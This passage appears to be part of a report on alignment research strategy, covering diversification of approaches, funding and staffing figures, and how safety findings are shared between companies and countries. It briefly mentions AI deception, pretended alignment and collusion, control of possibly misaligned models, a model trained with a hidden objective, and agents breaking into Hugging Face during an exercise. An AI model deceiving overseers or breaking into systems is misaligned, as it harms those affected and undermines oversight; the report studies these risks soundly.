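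Dung and Mai's work doesn't provide real numbers for this calculation. They judged each pair by argument rather than experiment, and a mark in their table could stand for a small chance of failure or a large one. They call the analysis exploratory and say that neither list is complete. They also chose conditions that threaten many kinds of technique and left out those that affect only one. Debate, for example, fails if people are as easily persuaded of a falsehood as of the truth. Leaving out such conditions makes the techniques look more alike than they are.

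The table is also inconsistent with the text in places. It marks iterated amplification as safe from pretended alignment and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. It marks whether extreme capabilities endanger Scientist AI as unclear, but the text treats them as a danger. These differences matter because Dung and Mai name Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses. The finding that the three cheapest techniques are similar is firmer, since the text and the table agree on it.

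A funder who wants an independent second bet may need a large budget. The long-term plan for Scientist AI involves training new models from scratch, so a small grant might have no more effect than one unit does in the example with a three-unit minimum. Dung and Mai suggest that well-funded public programmes are better placed to pursue such techniques than companies, which fear falling behind their rivals.

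### When researchers agree too soon

Even if researchers start with different approaches, they may abandon a good one after a few disappointing results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman describes four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so the last two try it while the other two continue with the old one.

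The new treatment is better, but both trials give slightly discouraging results. Each trial had a 40% chance of such a result, compared with 60% if the treatment were worse, so the chance of two was 16%. When all four researchers see both results, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all now favour the old treatment, so nobody tries the new one again. Further work on the old treatment provides no information about the new one, so they never discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56%, and she would have continued testing the new treatment.

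Zollman tested the idea with computer simulations of small groups. In some groups everyone saw all the results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only the results of two neighbours. The rings were more likely to settle on the better treatment, because a run of bad luck affected fewer people before someone could correct it, but they took much longer. Zollman found a similar trade-off between speed and reliability when he compared every possible network of six researchers.

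A common historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers abandoned in the mid-twentieth century and later found to be correct in most cases. According to the usual account, they abandoned it mainly because one large study found no bacteria in the stomach. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) re-examine that account in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* but agree that researchers gave up the theory too early.

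The simulations are a weak argument for keeping results private. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated them with a wider range of assumptions. In Zollman's version, the new treatment succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With the new treatment at 51%, the ring's advantage in a group of six fell to about two percentage points, and at 53% it effectively disappeared. Larger groups and larger trials also reduced it. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected group found it 99.1% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds.

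Alignment research may resemble the difficult cases in which the effect appears, especially where few people work on a question and experiments give unclear answers. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that losing data from other researchers does the most harm in such a community. They also point out that a community usually cannot tell in advance whether its problem is a difficult one. Adding researchers, running larger trials, or having some people test an approach they do not currently favour would improve its chances without the long delay. A funder can arrange the last of these by paying a few teams to continue with an unpopular approach while everyone publishes their results.

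Rosenstock and colleagues do accept a broader version of Zollman's argument, that a community benefits from a period of disagreement about which theory is right. But the disagreement has to end. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that maintain this variety can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. For alignment, this would mean that developers kept using weaker methods after someone had found a better one.

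### When findings add up

So far, we have assumed that each approach succeeds or fails by itself. In practice, a breakthrough might combine findings from many teams, with no single finding enough alone. Alignment would then be partly a summation good, and the best-shot rule would undervalue the smaller contributions.

In the example with a three-unit minimum, suppose four teams each spend one unit on the first approach. If they work in isolation, they all fall short of the minimum and achieve nothing. But if they publish everything and their findings add up, they have the same 37.5% chance of success as one team with four units. A funder can therefore concentrate money on one approach without giving it all to one team. In practice, duplicated work and poor communication would lower that chance, but the teams might also notice each other's mistakes.

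Findings from one approach can also help people working on others. Scherer notes that this strengthens the case for parallel research if teams learn from each other as they work, and for trying approaches one at a time if the lessons arrive only when a project is complete. Parallel research is also more attractive when several successes would each have some value. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that only the winner contributes, which they describe as a simplification. This assumption excludes independent confirmation of a discovery, which would be valuable for a method people intended to trust with dangerous systems.

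The benefits of completed safety techniques may also add up. Dung and Mai contrast the search for a single solution to alignment with defence in depth, where developers use several protections so that one can work when another fails. If two techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. Ten such techniques would all fail once in ten billion times. The second technique alone removes nine-tenths of the risk left by the first, but under a pure best-shot rule it would add nothing.

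If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, however, ten of them still fail 10% of the time, so the developer might as well use one, and the best-shot rule is correct. Real techniques probably fall between these extremes, so a second one would add some protection, but less than the calculation for independent failures suggests. The techniques also have to be compatible. Dung and Mai note that developers can easily combine human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering, but three of those four have nearly the same weaknesses. Debate and iterated amplification would add more variety, but both assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, while developers today give a model most of its abilities before they start to align it.

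## How alignment research is funded and divided among approaches

Money for alignment research comes from AI companies, philanthropists, governments and joint industry funds. The amounts have grown quickly since 2024, but most published figures are pledges. The best guide to the companies' own spending is a rough count of their alignment staff.

### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing more people into the field). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

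Grantees will spend much of this money in later years. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years, but it mainly collects data on AI progress rather than doing alignment research. Coefficient Giving's spending on alignment research during 2026 is therefore likely to be well below $1 billion.

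Governments run smaller programmes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched an open call named the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that the total had grown to £27 million by 20 February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) separately set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees of safety.

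In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with over $10 million from four companies and several philanthropists.

| Source of money | Amount | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Expected commitments, including security and fieldbuilding |
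| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024 | Programme budget |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | February 2026 | First round of grants |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | February 2025 | One research programme |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | October 2023 | Initial pledges |

None of these amounts show money already spent on research. Adding up the announcements would also count some money twice, because OpenAI's grant appears both in its own announcement and in the Alignment Project's total. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters.

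Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that less than 5% of staff work on safety at Anthropic, less than 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than 2% at Meta and less than 1% at xAI. It also puts Google DeepMind's 2024 spending at £1.3 billion, excluding most of the computing for its Gemini models. If safety staff cost as much as their colleagues, they would account for less than £39 million of that. This figure is very rough, since the computing could cost more than the people.

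### Where the people work

Arb Research sorted public work from the year to the end of November 2025 into about 70 approaches. For most, it estimated the number of full-time staff and listed papers and essays. The table shows some of the largest and smallest approaches.

| Approach | Estimated full-time staff | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Training models towards better behaviour ("iterative alignment") | Over 500 | 18 |
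| Reverse engineering a model's internal calculations | 100–200 | 33 |
| Attacking models to find their faults | Over 100 | 57 |
| Testing what models are capable of | Over 100 | 34 |
| Separating a model's internal activity into concepts | 50–100 | 44 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
| Control: getting useful work from models that may be misaligned | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong training | 2–20 | 4 |
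| Scientist AI | 1–10 | 2 |
| A mathematical theory of learning agents | 3 | 6 |

The first row has far more people than any other. It covers the teams at most large companies that adjust a model after its main training, and it includes human feedback and AI feedback, two methods that Dung and Mai found share most of their weaknesses. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind this work, including that a model will not be able to deceive its developers on its first attempt and that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. If either assumption is wrong, a large part of the field's effort is at risk at once.

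At the other extreme, at least 18 of the approaches have ten or fewer people. Some of these may need no more, because mathematicians can work in small groups with very little equipment. Others may be too small to produce anything useful. The number of approaches is therefore a poor measure of how well the field has diversified.

The estimates have large errors. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, are not specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. They counted the same people under several approaches, so the rows do not sum to the size of the field. One outline of a safety argument based on debate appears in three lists. The reviewers also used language models to filter their links and say that this caused systematic omissions. After publication, a commenter pointed out that one entry contained invented titles, and the entry now lists real ones.

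Paper counts are an even weaker guide than staff numbers. Three people working on mathematical theory have six works in the table, while over 500 working on iterative alignment have 18. Company teams put a lot of their effort into products, and OpenAI publishes much of its safety work in the long documents that accompany new models. The review does not total public funding, so it can't show how much money each approach receives.

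Even so, these errors are too small to explain the imbalance in the first row. A funder who wants an independent second bet has reason to consider the other rows.

### What became of the large bets

The best-known concentrated effort was OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, hoped that four years would be enough to solve the main technical problems of aligning systems much more capable than people. Much of their plan depended on building an automated alignment researcher.

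In its main published experiment, in December 2023, the team tested weak-to-strong training by training GPT-4 on answers from the much less capable GPT-2. The researchers measured whether GPT-4 merely copied GPT-2's mistakes. GPT-4 often did better than GPT-2, though on most tasks it did worse than when it was trained on correct answers.

In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI had fixed the amount in 2023 and kept buying more computing power, so even the full amount would have become a smaller share of its total over the four years.

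This is weak evidence about whether concentrated research works, since the team had neither the time nor, by these accounts, the resources it was promised. It is better evidence about the risk of relying on one company's internal promise, because outsiders could not enforce the 20% commitment and the same managers had to divide computing power between safety research and products that earned money.

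Some of the work continued elsewhere. Arb Research lists Leike as head of an Anthropic team that works on aligning more capable systems, and finds that between 2 and 20 people across the field still work on weak-to-strong training. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had several safety teams and was planning another for misalignment, but it had not named a successor to Superalignment or published an alignment agenda.

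ARIA's Safeguarded AI funds work on a single method. Researchers would write a mathematical model of the part of the world where an AI system acts, and a specification of acceptable outcomes. The system would then have to supply a proof that its proposed action meets the specification, or a calculated limit on the risk that it does not. A separate program would check the proof or limit and block actions that fail. People could then use an AI system they did not trust, as long as they trusted the checker, the specification and the model of the world.

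The last of these is the hardest to get right. A power grid is much easier to describe in equations than a conversation or a national economy, and a proof doesn't protect against anything the description leaves out. Arb Research found five works in the wider field of guaranteed-safe AI that year: two benchmarks, a toolchain for writing and checking software, a workshop report, and an essay. These are useful foundations, but they are far from a guarantee for a general-purpose model.

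Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, started LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors to build Scientist AI. Six months later, Arb Research estimated that between one and ten people were working on the idea and listed two works. The first was the original proposal by Bengio and colleagues, and the second was about the pitfalls of AI systems that automate scientific research, a different subject with a similar name. The funding clearly came well before the results, though six months is too soon to judge a new organisation fairly.

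The largest funding commitment so far is to Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for it, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that the news came out in the second week of July. Only $108 million is firm, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Resolution does not depend on an AI company, but it relies heavily on one philanthropy, since Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now.

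The founders of the organisation Resolution write that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself, and they plan to pursue several kinds of theory alongside experiments. A handful of research directors will choose what to work on and hire their own staff. With this grant, the funder is therefore betting heavily on a group of people, and it can do so without deciding which theory of alignment is correct.

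### Small grants from open calls

The Alignment Project let researchers in any relevant discipline, from computer science to cognitive science, apply for between £50,000 and £1 million, and a board of outside experts advised the funders. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. At the launch, the technology news site DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud computing credits was also available to applicants.

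The Alignment Project's whole funding round cost about $36 million, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million (£5.6 million). Resolution's grant is more than four times as large and would fund about 265 projects of the Alignment Project's average size.

Other funders make even smaller grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes one fund, started in 2017, that gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Such grants can support an unusual idea until somebody knows whether it deserves more money, but they are too small for research that needs a large team or a lot of computing power.

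Funders also choose grantees differently under the two kinds of funding. In an open call, they compare written proposals, so they can find people they have never met. Coefficient Giving backs teams it already believes in and encourages them to ask for more. It has also shortened its procedures, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to its first awards.

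A funder may concentrate its money in large grants because it lacks the staff to review many small proposals, a reason unrelated to the best-shot rule. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work. One grant of $160 million takes far less of that time than 265 grants of $600,000, even if each small grant is simpler.

It is too early to compare results. In October 2026, Resolution was about four months old, and the Alignment Project's grantees had known of their awards for less than eight months. A fair comparison would also have to use the best result from each side, since the open call could be a good use of money even if most of its small projects failed.

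The open call may not be repeated soon. When the UK government announced the first awards, it said a second round would follow, but by August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expected to offer other academic grants. Whatever the reasons for the change of plan, the founders of Resolution, the field's largest single bet, include the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of the team that ran the Alignment Project, one of the largest recent open calls.

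### One central laboratory

Some proposals would go further and gather safety research in one international institution. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues consider an "AI Safety Project" modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

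The economic case for the first proposal is that a treaty organisation can pool money for research that no country would fund alone. It could also publish its results without worrying about competitors.

Resolution gives the most detailed practical argument for size, although it is a private nonprofit. Its founders expect a partial success in one area to fill a gap in another. For example, theorists might prove that debate between two models has a safe outcome. The proof is useless if training never reaches that outcome, and researchers who study how models learn may be able to tell the theorists whether it does. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and highly capable AI arrives in three years, they will have only six exchanges, whereas people in the same building can have that many in a week.

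Security is another argument for large research organisations. AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with outside groups that cannot protect them from theft. Good protection is expensive. A large organisation can spread the cost over many projects, while small groups would each have to pay for it or do without the models.

However, CERN exists because physicists needed an accelerator, which is useless until it is complete. Most alignment research doesn't need a comparable machine. Resolution itself plans to run small and medium-sized experiments and rely heavily on existing models, without any large training runs. Scientist AI might be an exception, because it could require training a new kind of model from scratch.

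A central laboratory would also put the choice of approaches in fewer hands. Resolution tries to address this by giving its research directors autonomy, but they all report to one chief scientist. An international body would also have to satisfy its member governments. If its leaders lost interest in a line of research, there might be nobody outside to continue it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and beneficial and that alignment needs more diverse research. OpenAI has an obvious interest in opposing a central body that might restrict it, but the argument for diversity can be judged on its merits.

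Ho and colleagues raise two further difficulties. The laboratory might take safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, where their advice could have the most effect. Those companies might also be unwilling to give it access to their models, for commercial or security reasons. The laboratory could also take years to set up. CERN's founding members signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started running in 1957. An AI laboratory could rent computers instead of building a machine, but governments would still have to agree on a site, a budget and rules for access.

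On balance, the case for a few large organisations is stronger than the case for one. Researchers in an organisation of 40 to 80 people, the size Resolution hopes to reach within two years, can share security and talk every day. Putting the whole field under one management would add comparatively little to those benefits and would remove the protection that rival groups provide against a bad decision.

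### What the field is short of

Whether splitting the money is wasteful depends on what it is meant to buy. If computing power is scarce and experiments are only useful above a certain size, small grants are wasteful. If good ideas are scarce, it makes sense to fund many people who might have one. If too few people can lead the research, more money for one team may simply draw leaders away from another.

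Computing is a constraint for some projects. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, which requires a great deal of computing. Its founders were preparing to raise at least ten times their initial target of $100–150 million if the early work succeeds. Funders can buy computing from commercial suppliers, but access to a company's unreleased models is harder to obtain because the company has to agree.

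Alignment research has many open questions but far fewer promising solutions. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists problems from detecting unusual behaviour to supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Anthropic's researchers write that they would like to see progress on many of these but lack the capacity to work on them. The founders of Resolution believe that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, though they have an interest in saying so.

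The evidence for a shortage of people is stronger. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution says there are too few experienced researchers to found new teams, and admits that it may make this worse by recruiting the same people. It does not plan to take on beginners who need a lot of supervision, so it will add little to the next generation of experienced researchers. Both organisations are hiring and have reason to stress the shortage, but a funder with a billion dollars to commit would be unlikely to complain of too few people if money were the main problem.

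Suppose a field has five people who can lead a research team, each with an independent approach that has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If a large grant funds a new organisation that hires three of them to work together on a single approach, the field goes from five approaches to three, and the joint one needs a 27% chance of success to keep the overall chance at 41%. If the three instead keep their own approaches, and working together raises each one's chance from 10% to 12%, the overall chance rises to 45%.

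When research is limited by a shortage of experienced people, a funder loses little by dividing money among teams that already have good leaders. It loses more by paying those leaders to abandon different approaches for the same one. Money for training new research leaders would ease the shortage, but it takes years to have an effect, a serious drawback for anyone who expects highly capable AI soon. Automated research might ease the shortage sooner, if people can tell good results from bad ones quickly enough.

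## How safety findings are shared between developers and countries

A safety breakthrough can help other developers only if they learn enough about it to reproduce it. Developers share their findings through channels ranging from public papers to private exchanges between a few companies, and nearly all of these leave out some information.

### From open papers to silence

Publishing a paper is the most open way to share a safety finding. In March 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which it trained a version of its model Claude to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to discover the objective. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. A reader at another company learns which kinds of investigation worked and can set up a similar test. But Anthropic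 did not release the model, so the reader can't check the result directly or try a new technique on the same model.

When a developer releases a tool, others don't have to rebuild the method from a written description. In May 2025, Anthropic released software that traces how concepts inside a model combine to produce an answer. It worked at first on small open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), such as one of Google's Gemma models. To use it on a different model, a developer has to train a new set of the extra components that translate the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

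Tools and datasets used only to question a model are easier to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute that several countries' safety institutes used in a joint trial. However, if public test questions end up in a model's training data, the model can score well without being any safer.

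Some developers also publish the document that describes how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released a new "constitution" for Claude in January 2026 and gave up the copyright, so anyone can copy or adapt it. Rivals can read how Anthropic thinks a model should act when, for example, a user's request conflicts with other people's interests. They do not get the training data or the procedure that makes Claude follow the document, so two companies could start from the same text and produce models that behave quite differently.

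In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. Each company ran its own internal tests on models the other had already released (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy but rarely invented an answer. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were often willing to help with clearly harmful requests in simulated conversations.

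OpenAI and Anthropic each received a list of faults in their models from people who had not built them and did not share the builders' blind spots. Neither company received the other's training methods, so OpenAI learned that Claude was more cautious but not how to make its own models equally cautious. Felstead sees testing only public models as a weakness, because customers were already using a model by the time the testers found a fault in it.

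The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Felstead lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members can learn about a flaw before it is safe to make the flaw public. Very few details are public, so outsiders can't tell whether members receive a full account of a problem or only a warning that one exists. Companies outside the group, including xAI and every Chinese developer, have no right to this information.

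Companies sometimes withhold safety findings. In April 2025, a researcher at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind said the company routinely publishes such work after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. When a company suppresses a result, other researchers may spend money finding it again, or may never look for it because they don't know it exists.

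### How much the companies publish

The leading AI companies publish a modest amount of safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Acharya counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month combined. The count leaves out work that appears only in the documents accompanying new models, where OpenAI puts much of its safety research. Nobody outside the companies knows how many results they withheld.

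AI companies appear to have become more secretive in general. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score AI companies on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the academics had also changed the questions.

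Neither measure is specific to safety research. In the same month as the Financial Times report, DeepMind published a long paper on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI. So there is fairly good evidence that companies disclose less about their models, but only weak evidence that they publish less safety research. Disclosing less about models could still make safety papers less useful, because a method that changes how a model learns is hard to copy without knowing how the developer trained the model.

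### Why companies withhold results

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason developers don't share safety findings. Suppose a company finds a safety method that would also improve its rivals' products, so publishing it would cost the company 10 in lost sales. Publication would also cut the chance that a rival's model causes a disaster from 3% to 1%. If the disaster would cost the company 200 and the rest of the world 10,000, publication would save the company 4 on average and everyone else 200. The company would still lose 6 overall, so it keeps the method secret.

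Other people could pay the company to publish, but in 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow identified a problem with selling information. Buyers don't know what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay.

Security can justify keeping a finding secret, at least temporarily. If researchers discover a way to bypass the safeguards on many companies' models, publishing it helps attackers until each company has fixed its own. The researchers can warn the other companies privately and publish later. Some developers also fear that a safety paper will help others build more capable systems.

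Fear of embarrassment is a less defensible reason to withhold safety findings. A company that publishes a fault in its model reveals it to customers, rivals and regulators. Former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company was especially reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish unflattering results about their own models in August 2025. It probably helped that both had agreed to do so, since neither would look bad alone.

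### The legal risk of working together

Competition (antitrust) law restricts private exchanges much more than open publication. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides by itself to publish a method has made no agreement, but two companies that exchange unpublished results may have made one.

Felstead explains that American courts judge such agreements by two main standards. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits, which lawyers call *per se* illegality. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. He expects joint testing, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research to pass the rule of reason in most cases.

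Whether a safety collaboration is legal under antitrust law can depend on its details. If engineers who exchange safety data also reveal release dates or planned prices, their companies could use the information to compete less. Two companies might also agree on a minimum price for their safest models in order to fund more safety research, or agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. Courts could treat either agreement as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' motives.

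An agreement to pause development carries more antitrust risk than an exchange of findings. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, tell each other when a model fails, and stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. If each company decides independently whether to pause, the legal risk is small. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court may find that they are illegally restricting output. Separate contracts with the same outside auditor are also risky, because one company's failed test would still halt another's work. A legally required pause would not violate antitrust law.

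Felstead proposes two changes to legislation and two steps that the antitrust agencies (the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission) could take without Congress.

| Proposal | What it would do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The Act already applies the rule of reason to joint research contracts and can limit damages to actual losses instead of three times that amount. The amendment would extend it to temporary safety pauses. | Congress would have to pass it, and the Act protects only work under a contract |
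| Exempt exchanges of information about severe AI risks | Companies could share information to prevent, investigate or reduce such a risk, as a 2015 law allows for cybersecurity threats | Congress would have to pass it |
| Issue new guidelines on collaboration | The guidelines would replace those that the agencies withdrew in December 2024 and name safety research as a protected activity | Private parties could still sue, and a new administration could change its priorities |
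| Encourage companies to request a business review | The Department of Justice would tell a company whether it currently intends to sue over a particular plan | The department can decline to answer, or change its mind later |

Felstead thinks the information exemption has considerable merit. The exemption also addresses a gap in the rule of reason, under which courts consider a practice's effects on competition but not on safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because cheap engineering could endanger the public.

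It is less clear that the law stops companies from sharing. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 to clarify what cooperation on safety the law permits, so the concern is real. But Felstead gives no example of a project abandoned for legal reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without any change in the law. New guidelines would be an easy way to find out how much the legal uncertainty matters, though they would not address concerns about trade secrets or embarrassment.

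### What rival countries can afford to share

Governments have occasionally given safety technology to an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Each country benefited if the other's weapons were less likely to explode by accident. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

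This case comes close to fitting the best-shot claim, since one country made the discovery and shared it with its main rival. An alignment method might be harder to separate from the technology it protects. A lock can go on a bomb that somebody else designed, but a new training method may make sense only to someone who knows how the rest of the model's training works.

Researchers share safety findings across borders more freely than governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

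In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all speaking for themselves. Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper and two Singaporean officials coordinated the writing of the resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

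The contributors define "areas of mutual interest" as research products and information that developers would gain from sharing widely, even with competitors. They compare these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing to sell aircraft. Their examples are certain ways of verifying claims about AI systems, standards for managing risk, evaluations of risk, and the thresholds at which a risk requires action. They reason that an AI accident harms everyone, while such safety advances give their owners very little competitive advantage.

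That second condition excludes much alignment research. An aligned model is also a better product, as Guest and colleagues pointed out, so a method that reliably produced one would give its owner a large advantage. Most items on the Singapore list help people measure danger or check promises. They are useful, but they are not the breakthrough that the best-shot claim describes. A developer might guard that breakthrough more closely than anything on the list.

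Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of safety research by the risk of cooperating on them with a rival. They ask whether the work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm. They judge two areas less challenging than the other two but don't rank the areas within each pair.

| Area | Judgement | Main risks | Ways to reduce them |
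|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or the computers behind them | Less challenging | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner builds in a hidden flaw that lets it cheat | Limit what inspectors can see, develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols: written standards and procedures | Less challenging | Countries promote standards that favour their own companies | Write down what both sides already know and avoid sensitive subjects |
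| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | More challenging | A partner uses the computers to build something dangerous, or sabotages them | Add safeguards, or share only general testing software |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do and how they behave | More challenging | Tests reveal military secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Test for false or biased answers instead of skill at cyberattacks |

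Evaluations are one of the two harder areas partly because the techniques testers use to get the best possible performance from a model can also improve the product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers now build similar instructions into some of their systems. The Singapore document cites Bucknall and colleagues when it includes risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest. This is consistent with their work if "risk evaluations" means the less sensitive ones, but a government would have to decide which those are.

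Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by argument and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperating in each area. They say explicitly that the harder areas are not ones to avoid. A country might reasonably accept more risk for a more valuable result.

### The US–China talks

Officials from the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

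In Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a Chinese foreign ministry announcement reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the talks would take place by November. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The announcement also didn't specify which incidents would count or what each country would tell the other.

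In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Hundreds of agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo said that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other.

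A channel of this kind would share news of failures instead of methods for preventing them. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is closer to an exchange of research. Such testing falls within evaluations, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider more challenging.

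The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for more communication about AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

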